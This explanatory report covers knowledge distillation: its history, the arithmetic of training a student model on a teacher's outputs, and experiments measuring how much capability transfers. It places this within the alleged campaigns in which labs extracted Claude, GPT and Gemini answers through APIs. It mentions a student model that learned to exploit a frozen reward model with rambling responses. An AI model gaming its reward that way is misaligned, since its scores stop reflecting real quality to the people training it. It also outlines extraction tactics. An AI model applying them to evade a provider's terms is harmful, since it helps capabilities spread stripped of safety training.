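# Distillation from Frontier Model Outputs: How Training on a Rival's Answers Gets Around Limits on Compute and Secrecy

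## What distillation is and why it matters to a technological lead

Distillation is a method of training one artificial intelligence model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. Engineers devised the method to shrink models they owned, and AI companies still use it for that. But a developer can also buy answers from another company's model, save them, and train a student on them.

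In 2025 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic and Google have since described large campaigns against their own models, Claude and Gemini. Beijing rejects the accusations. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published by Just Security, argues for sanctions but acknowledges that in spring 2026 the public debate still rested on what the targeted companies had chosen to disclose. The dispute is partly about broken terms of service, but mostly about the lead of the companies that make frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. That lead is worth little if a fast follower, a developer that arrives soon afterwards by learning from the leader's product, can reach the same ability for much less money.

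### How developers build and sell a model

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. A large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them little by little over an enormous number of examples, and the resulting file of weights contains more or less everything the training achieved.

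The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by a large international group of researchers, describes how developers train models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce example responses, and in reinforcement learning the developer rewards outputs that score well, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Post-training needs less compute (the processing power, mostly from those chips, used to train and run models) but a lot of human labour, because people have to write and grade the examples. A strong model's answers are especially useful at this stage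 because they can replace examples that a developer would otherwise pay people to write.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that since January 2025, progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from making models bigger. Much of that extra compute goes into generating reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that many recent models write before a final answer. Traces are useful for distillation because they contain the working as well as the result.

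A developer with a finished model can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Developers usually sell access to other businesses through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's outputs but not its weights.

### From shrinking models to training on text

The technique is older than chatbots. In the early 2000s researchers often got their best results from ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, but these were slow and took a lot of computing power to run. In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues trained a single neural network to imitate an ensemble on eight yes-or-no classification problems. According to the summary in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021), the network performed about as well as the ensemble while being "1000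 times smaller and 1000 times faster", and clearly beat the ensemble's best single model.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the idea at Google and gave it its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought others had missed it because researchers tended to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move into a model of a different shape. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. If that is right, a student can acquire it by observing the teacher's outputs, without access to its internals.

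In their version, the student learns from more than a list of right answers. A model that classifies images gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance it gives to a carrot. Those small probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, and a plain label such as "car" leaves it out.

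Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how much information can be carried by the small probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. They chose the correction by looking at the test results, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The smaller network had learned about threes from the probabilities the large one gave for images of other digits. In speech recognition, a single model distilled from an ensemble of ten kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain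 in accuracy over an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data.

The motive was practical. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Dean, now Google's chief AI scientist, recalled that his team had trained perhaps 50 specialist models on 300 million images. He said the models performed much better together, but serving 50 models to users was impractical. Distillation was a way to compress them into one.

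A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so no student could match a teacher's probability for each one. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) addressed this problem for machine translation. They found that matching the teacher's probabilities one word at a time helped. They also tried a cruder method, in which the teacher translated every sentence in the training set and the student trained on those translations instead of the human ones. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, reduces the procedure to two steps, in which the teacher generates text and the student trains on it.

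The crude version did better than word-by-word matching from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. That is a little surprising, because one translation shows very little of what a teacher knows. From German to English, the teacher's chosen translation had on average only 1.3% of the probability it spread over all possible translations. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. It also beat an equally small model trained without distillation on BLEU, a standard score for translations, by 4.2 points when both used the fastest way of generating text and by 1.7 when both used a slower, more careful search.

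Kim and Rush owned both of their models and wanted translation software that would run on a phone. But their result also matters to companies that sell access to models. Outsiders mostly lack the access to a teacher's calculations that they would need to match its probabilities, but any paying customer receives the sentences it generates and can train a model on those.

Frontier labs still distil their own models, which was the technique's original use. Dean described how Google distils its larger Gemini models, including some it never releases, into the cheaper and faster Flash line. He said that for several generations the new Flash had been as good as the previous, larger Pro model or substantially better. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese labs of such attacks, also calls the method legitimate and says that frontier labs "routinely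 distill their own models" to give customers smaller, cheaper versions. Outsiders use the same technique. Their distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it, and phrases such as "distillation attack" are used by the companies and governments that object.

Dean also pointed out that a company needs the frontier model before it can distil anything from it. Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher model, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

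### Other ways to copy a rival

Public debate often conflates distillation with theft. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against this kind of extraction. Government Executive (2026) reported that a June 2026 US government memo directs officials to work with companies to keep advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised", and lists distillation among the concerns. Theft and distillation differ in what the copier obtains and what it still has to do.

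Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it the same day on suitable chips. A distiller, without access to the weights, trains a different model that can have its own size and design. It resembles the teacher mainly in the areas where the distiller asked questions. A company protects weights by locking down its servers, but distillation works through the product that the company wants people to use.

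Distillation also differs from a leak of trade secrets. An employee who takes a training recipe to a competitor passes on knowledge of how to build the model, but the competitor must then find the chips and data to follow it. Distillation gives the competitor examples of what the finished model can do, without an explanation of how it was built. A distiller may be able to guess some of the recipe from the outputs, but does not need to.

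The owner of an open-weight model has published its weights, so a developer can fine-tune it by continuing the training, subject to the licence, without any hidden access. The developer can easily combine this with distillation by downloading an open-weight model, which saves the cost of pretraining, and then fine-tuning it on answers from a closed one.

Reading a rival's papers is the oldest route and the least controversial. DeepSeek, for instance, has published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites both as examples of what a lab with few chips can invent. Anyone may use these methods but still has to train a model.

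It can be hard to tell by which route a lab gained an ability. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, according to which a few Chinese labs extracted abilities from American models, and those abilities then reached other Chinese labs through published techniques and open-weight releases. Some of those other labs may have gained the abilities just by downloading a model.

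### What a lead consists of

There are two usual explanations for why some developers stay ahead. The first is that they have more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts only five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The second is that they have unpublished advantages, such as better training methods, better data, or ways to get more out of the same chips.

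Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how far the test scores of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 could be explained by training compute, release date and the company that made each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Further back, company-specific techniques and progress shared across the field mattered much more, a finding that the research group's own account of the study, MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), also emphasizes. The study is the best direct evidence for the compute explanation, but it cannot isolate the effect of distillation. This kind of regression credits to the company whatever makes its models consistently better than their compute predicts, which could be a secret method, cleaner data or training on a stronger rival's answers.

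The argument that methods matter to a technological lead rests on how quickly they improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of that speed. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues, working back from prices, estimate about threefold. At these rates, an ability that needs 100 units of compute today will need roughly 25 to 35 a year from now. The estimates agree well, though Amodei's is a guess, and none separates widely known methods from those that a single company keeps secret.

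The two explanations also overlap, because compute helps labs develop methods. Epoch AI points out that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, such as testing whether a promising idea still works at a larger scale. A lab short of chips has a stronger reason to take risks on efficient designs, but it can run fewer experiments to test them.

If the lead comes from compute, controlling chips can protect it, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are imperfect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia, though this is an inference from trade patterns, not a count of seized goods. If the lead comes from methods, secrecy can protect it, and developers have largely adopted it. Bengio and colleagues write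 that the public and governments have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are made.

Selling access to a model may weaken both protections at once. A good answer to a hard question depends on the compute and methods used to build the model, but a customer gets it for the price of a request. A student trained on enough such answers could gain part of the teacher's ability even if its developer has neither the chips nor the methods used to build the teacher. The seller could prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls because competitors can obtain abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It also says that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, which it considers a reason to keep the controls. Anthropic sells the models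 and has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in both claims. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, also recommends measures that address distillation and access to advanced chips together. Just Security takes the scale and persistence of the reported campaigns as a sign that Chinese labs find distillation valuable, but adds that the public record does not yet show how central it is to any one lab's development.

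## From a model's answers to another model's training data

A developer that distils through an API spends much of its effort building a dataset. It chooses prompts, sends them to the teacher model, discards the bad responses and fine-tunes its student model on the rest. It often continues with reinforcement learning, where the teacher can also grade the student's answers or supply exercises.

### Choosing prompts and collecting responses

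A student mostly learns the skills that the prompts asked of its teacher, so a distiller chooses prompts to target particular skills. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) ran a small-scale distillation to test defences against it. The 10,000 prompts consisted of 3,000 competition maths problems, 3,000 programming challenges and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as explanations and creative writing. Maths and programming suit distillation because software can check the answers. The teacher was a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, and the student was an older Qwen model half its size.

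A distiller can also reuse existing prompts. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and gathered the responses of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to them. These prompts cover whatever ordinary users ask, which is useful to a developer that wants a better general assistant.

The companies and governments that object to distillation describe narrower choices. Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude used repetitive prompts, in tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, lists the usual targets in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as maths and science, coding and tool use, image interpretation, and general reasoning. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation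 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese lab Moonshot AI of distilling software engineering and maths skills, among others.

The distiller can store final answers, reasoning traces or records of tool use. A model that repairs a program, for example, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. A record of that session includes the order of the steps and the recovery from a failure, which the repaired program does not. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026, *The Distillation Game*) argue that nearly any output can become training data, including corrections and feedback on someone else's solution, so hiding reasoning traces does not prevent distillation.

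Companies often hide their models' reasoning or show customers only a summary of it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek therefore had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed responses. This text can still be useful for training, but because the model writes it after the fact, it may not match the steps that led to the answer.

Jiang's student trained on whatever the teacher returned. Jiang notes that a more careful distiller could send each prompt several times and combine the responses, or check answers and drop the wrong ones. Allouah and colleagues estimated how much training on each response would reduce the student's errors on a separate set of problems, and gave the more useful responses exponentially more weight. One low-value response starts with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed and then just repeats the word "raiding". The weighting helped a lot when the teacher's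 owner had altered its outputs to hinder distillation. With an ordinary teacher, it changed the student's accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms, so it seems to matter mainly when many responses are bad.

### What the student learns to match

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from a target. In Hinton and colleagues' version the target is the teacher's full list of probabilities. A classifier first gives every label $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

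$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. Suppose an image of a car gets a score of 10 for "car", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the two smaller probabilities, which hardly changed the loss at a temperature of 1, are now large enough to teach the student that cars resemble garbage trucks more than carrots. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 for a fairly large student that learned to read digits, but 2.5 to 4 worked better for a tiny one. They suspected that a student too small to absorb everything does better if it ignores the lowest scores.

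*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual combined loss. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label, it is

$$L = \alpha T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}} \; - \; (1-\alpha) \log q_y^{(1)}$$

The superscripts give the temperature. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The last term is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which scales the training signal from the teacher's probabilities by roughly $1/T^2$. Without it, the correct labels would dominate.

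A language model makes the same sort of prediction over and over. It generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position $t$ it gives a probability to every token $a$ in its vocabulary, based on the context $c_t$ (the prompt plus the response so far). Someone who can run the teacher can therefore train the student on

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_a p(a \mid c_t)\, \log q(a \mid c_t)$$

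API customers see only the tokens $y_t$ that the teacher happened to produce, so the inner sum shrinks to a single term:

$$L_{\text{API}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid c_t)$$

This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. A token to which the student gave a probability of 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 5% adds 3.0. *SODA* (2026) notes that developers compute the loss only on the response, so the student reads the prompt but is not trained to reproduce it.

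Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "therefore" 25% and "but" 5%. The full loss includes all three figures, while the customer sees only one word. Kim and Rush point out that the customer's loss, averaged over many sampled responses, approaches the full loss. It does so slowly, however. Estimating the 5% to within about one percentage point takes about 475 samples from exactly the same context, and the same context rarely recurs because responses diverge after a few words. Outcomes with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in samples, though such small probabilities can show whether a handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. If the teacher always returns its most probable response, as Jiang's did, repeating a question reveals nothing new.

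The loss matters less than this arithmetic suggests, because the student is usually a pretrained model that has already learned that "therefore" can replace "so" and needs only a small adjustment. Kim and Rush's students did well when trained on a single translation of each sentence. Text also has an advantage over probabilities. Two models often divide text into different tokens, which makes their lists of probabilities hard to compare, but a customer can retokenize plain text for the student.

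### One problem in three forms

How much a model learns from a response depends heavily on how much of the working the response includes. Allouah and colleagues print part of a trace for a school maths problem that asks how far Jack has driven in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. Suppose a customer receives the response in one of three forms. The token counts treat each word, number and arithmetic sign as one token and ignore punctuation. Real models divide text less neatly and often split long numbers.

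| Form | Response | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 999,000 | 1 |
| Summary | Worked out the yearly mileage, multiplied it by nine and checked the result. The answer is 999,000. | 17 |
| Full trace | Jack drives 37,000 miles every 4 months. A year has 12 months, and 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so he drives 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles a year. Over 9 years that is 9 × 111,000 = 999,000. Check: 9 years is 108 months, 108 ÷ 4 = 27, and 27 × 37,000 = 999,000. The answer is 999,000. | 60 |

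Training on the answer alone raises the probability of "999,000" straight after the question. A student that cannot do the whole calculation in one step can lower its loss only by memorising the answer or guessing better. The summary adds a plan (find the yearly figure, then multiply) but omits the 3 and the 111,000, so the student has to work out how to carry it out. The trace contains every intermediate result, and the student predicts each one only after seeing the steps that lead to it.

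The student does not learn equally from all 60 tokens. The first sentence repeats the question, and if the student already gives each of that sentence's seven tokens a probability of 99%, they add only 0.07 to the loss in total. Most of the benefit probably comes from a dozen or so tokens where the student would have written something else, such as those where the answer starts to divide 12 by 4 or to check the result another way. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities would also see how likely the teacher considered every alternative token at each of the 60 positions.

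The value of including worked steps in the training data depends on the subject. When Jiang removed them, the student model's maths suffered badly but its coding did not, since a finished program already contains most of its own reasoning.

### Grading, ranking and setting exercises

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response. A program can compare an answer to the driving problem with 999,000, but it cannot easily grade an essay. A distiller can instead send the student's response to the teacher with a rubric (a list of criteria) and use the teacher's mark as the reward. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way. The Frontier Model Forum says that a grader's explanation is more useful to a distiller than its mark, because it shows what the grader looks for and how it finds errors.

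It is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either a mark. A developer can have the teacher compare pairs of responses and then train a separate reward model on its choices. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score $D$ and sets the probability that $A$ beats $B$ to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(D(A)-D(B))}}$$

Equal scores make it 50%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices.

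Chi and colleagues did this without requesting any rankings. They assumed that GPT-5's stored response to a prompt was always better than the student's, and trained the reward model to score it higher. They first fine-tuned the student on GPT-5's responses for one pass through the data. Then, over two passes of reinforcement learning, they trained the student to raise its score while continuing to train the reward model to distinguish the student's responses from GPT-5's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps. When they froze the reward model instead, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing rambling responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

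The method beat plain fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but it rewarded resemblance to GPT-5 rather than correctness, and the main judge was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The teacher's responses need to be collected only once, so a distiller that has stored them can run all of the reinforcement learning after losing its account.

The teacher can also write the tasks that the student trains on. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. A student trained on such tasks may never train on an answer the teacher wrote, so the teacher's style is probably harder to recognise in the student's responses. The teacher's responses can also be used to grade the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that compares the teacher's and student's responses to a prompt, turns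 the differences into a rubric for that prompt, and rewards the student for meeting it.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions has a basic weakness. The student is trained to continue from correct steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it writes "12 ÷ 4 = 4", the teacher's solutions never covered that situation, and its next steps may be worse.

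These errors can compound. If a student has a small chance of making a mistake at each step, and each mistake can spoil everything after it, the worst-case damage grows with the square of the response's length. Song and Zheng trace this argument to earlier work on imitation learning, where the remedy was to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner actually reached. This lowers the worst-case damage if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

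On-policy distillation applies the remedy to language models. The student writes a response, and the teacher assesses each token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach. The on-policy version is more like having a chess program grade each of the beginner's own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". A common grade for a token is

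$$r_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid c_t)}{q(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

The grade is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave a wrong "4" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the grade is −4.1, and training makes it less probable. But a negative grade does not identify the right token, so Song and Zheng describe variants that also show the student some of the teacher's preferred alternatives.

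This version requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which few API customers can get. A company that owns the teacher can use it, as can anyone with a strong open-weight model. Other customers have to approximate it by having the teacher continue the student's partial solutions, mark its attempts, or critique and improve them. Chi and colleagues' reward model is another substitute. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all Chinese models, as signs that labs are moving towards training on a model's own attempts. These reports do not show that a rival's model was the teacher.

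### Uptake by accident

A model can also learn from another without anyone planning it. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and on websites, and developers collect much of the public web for pretraining. When a model trains on these answers, it minimizes the negative log-probability of tokens that another model produced, which is the same loss used by a developer who trains on answers bought through an API.

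Accidental uptake of a rival's answers usually has a much weaker effect than a deliberate campaign. Nobody chose the prompts, the responses are a small, unlabelled part of a huge collection, and the people who posted them may have edited them or kept only the ones they liked. But accidental uptake also makes deliberate distillation harder to identify. A model that uses a rival's characteristic phrases, or even gives the rival's name as its own, may have learned to do so from the web, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of unauthorised distillation. A large volume of requests from a lab's accounts would be much stronger evidence.

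### Where the process fails

Some of the teacher's responses will be wrong. Jiang replaced up to 30% of the responses with plausible errors to test the effect. The student's maths and coding scores barely changed, and its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The effect is surprisingly small, but the student was already competent before this training, and a weaker model might be affected more. Checking only the final answers misses wrong reasoning that leads to a correct answer. For example, a trace can calculate the number of four-month periods in a year by dividing 9 by 3, instead of 12 by 4, and still reach the correct answer of 999,000 miles.

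A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which, for a student of fixed size and a fixed amount of training, stronger teachers helped up to a point and then hurt the student's performance. The best teacher changed when the student had more training. One plausible reason is that a strong model skips steps. A teacher may go straight from 27 × 37,000 to 999,000, while a small student needs several lines of multiplication. A mismatch between teacher and student also affects on-policy distillation, because a teacher that is good at solving a problem from the start can be bad at continuing the student's flawed attempt. In one maths experiment, the longer the student's part of the solution, the less often the teacher finished it correctly.

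The student can also copy the surface wording of the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues trained one student with plain fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. They found that the fine-tuned student's word sequences overlapped more with GPT-5's, but it scored lower on quality.

Skills that the prompts never elicit are the hardest to transfer through text. Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on images of 7s and 8s, and after they corrected its bias towards those two digits, it correctly identified about 87% of images across all ten. As with the missing 3s, it had learned the other digits from the teacher's small probabilities, and a sampled answer contains far less of that information. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the largest student on GPT-5's responses raised its score slightly, from 50.0 to 50.6, on the kind of prompts it had trained on, but lowered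 it from 49.1 to 48.2 on one set of prompts from elsewhere.

The same gap may explain a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can gain strong coding ability but little or none of the teacher's safety training. The Forum's members sell the models that others distil, so they stand to benefit from the warning, but the mechanism is plausible. A teacher's refusals appear only in its answers to requests it should refuse, and a distiller who wants coding skills has little reason to send such requests.

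## How much capability transfers in controlled experiments

In a controlled test of distillation, researchers measure a student model's score, train it on a teacher's outputs, and then measure it again on problems it has not seen. Better tests also train a copy of the same student by another method, because almost any extra training can raise a score. The students in these experiments range in size from 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, has 671 billion.

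### The imitation debate of 2023

In 2023 several groups trained open models on the answers of OpenAI's chatbots. Stanford's Alpaca was a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Vicuna's developers claimed that their similar model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

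"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Most of the conversations came from a website where users share them. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

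On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, more ChatGPT data did nothing for the students or made them worse. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA correctly answered 20% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, before the training and 15% afterwards, against ChatGPT's 31%. The students had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). Asked to compare two reinforcement-learning methods, one student copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

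Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already has. Switching to a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT data. They considered imitation only a moderate concern for companies with a large lead in compute, data or methods.

Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked on a skill the training data covered. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten examples, and trained fresh copies of LLaMA on them. The 13-billion-weight model's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Imitation failed on skills that ordinary chat rarely exercises, and ordinary chat in 2023 contained few long worked solutions to hard problems. The researchers acknowledged that they had used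 simple ways of collecting data and had not tried reinforcement learning with the teacher's help.

### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and visible reasoning traces, along with smaller models it had made by distilling R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. Whether R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models is disputed.

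Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared distillation with applying reinforcement learning directly to the small model. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on maths, coding and science problems, and it solved 47.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The model of the same size trained on R1's traces solved 72.6%, and R1 itself solved 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, the scores were 55.0%, 62.1% and 71.5%, in the same order.

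The comparison favors distillation partly because R1's training had already done the compute-intensive search for good ways to solve problems. However, Guo and colleagues expected that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation also did well against other groups' reinforcement learning, with far less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a student of the same size that learned from 920 unfiltered R1 solutions to old AIME problems. It consistently beat three of the best openly available models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

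*s1* is the best-known experiment with so little data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its reasoning traces and answers. They discarded any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 of the rest, spread over 50 subject areas, with a preference for long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

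Muennighoff and colleagues also collected scores for other groups' models of the same size. Their figures, together with the reinforcement-learning result from Guo and colleagues, show how close each student came to its teacher's score on the 2024 AIME.

| 32-billion-weight model | Teacher | Training examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | none | none | 26.7% | – |
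| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen with direct reinforcement learning | none | – | 47.0% | – |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

The AIME had only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little, but the pattern is fairly clear. More data from the same teacher helped, but with sharply diminishing returns, as 47 times as many examples of R1's work added about nine points. The quality of the teacher and the choice of questions mattered at least as much. Sky-T1, with a weaker teacher, scored below s1 despite having 17 times the data. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average. Training on the full pool of 59,000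 gave no substantial improvement over the careful selection.

Making s1 keep working whenever it would have stopped early raised its score to 56.7%. The gain of two more solved problems came from extra compute when the model was run, not from the teacher.

The traces probably taught the student to work at length, check its steps and try another approach, using knowledge it had from pretraining. The 1,000 examples are unlikely to contain much new mathematics, and s1 improved even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of its training answers correct. The student trained on 920 examples also wrote much longer responses than its rivals. This fits the 2023 view of fine-tuning, except that the base models of 2025 were much stronger, so the traces had more to bring out.

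One experiment suggests that training on R1's traces can also add abilities that the base model could not find by itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave 7-billion-weight models up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a skill but rarely uses it, many attempts should reveal it. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not extend what the base model could solve, but the student trained on R1's traces solved more problems than the base at every number of attempts. The comparison covers only one student, however, and DeepSeek had trained it on a great deal of data.

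### Traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini

R1 and Gemini were showing their reasoning when these groups collected it. Allouah and colleagues used newer closed commercial models as teachers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights. For each of two problem collections, they trained it on roughly 5,000 problems and tested it on others from the same collection. GSM8K contains school word problems, like the one about Jack's driving, and MATH contains much harder competition problems. As a control, they trained another copy on only the questions and correct answers, without a teacher. The scores are averages over three runs.

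| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, training on the traces raised the student's score about 50 points more than training on plain answers, but on MATH the difference was between 1 and 5 points. Allouah and colleagues emphasize the large gains over the untrained model, though most of the student's improvement on MATH came from the answers.

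The starting score of 0.76% is also suspiciously low for a model of this kind. Perhaps the model often failed to give its answer in the required form before distillation. A model with 3 billion weights can probably also do some school arithmetic when it writes out the steps, and training on traces probably mostly got it to write them out. In that case, the 50-point gain overstates how much ability moved from the teacher to the student.

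Allouah and colleagues also varied how much of the teacher's output the student trained on. Training on summaries raised the student's score by a useful amount, though less than training on fuller traces, and answers alone were generally less informative than either. The difference between summaries and fuller traces is unclear, because Allouah's team elsewhere describes all of the commercial models' outputs as summaries. The "full" traces were probably worked solutions that customers can see, not the hidden reasoning.

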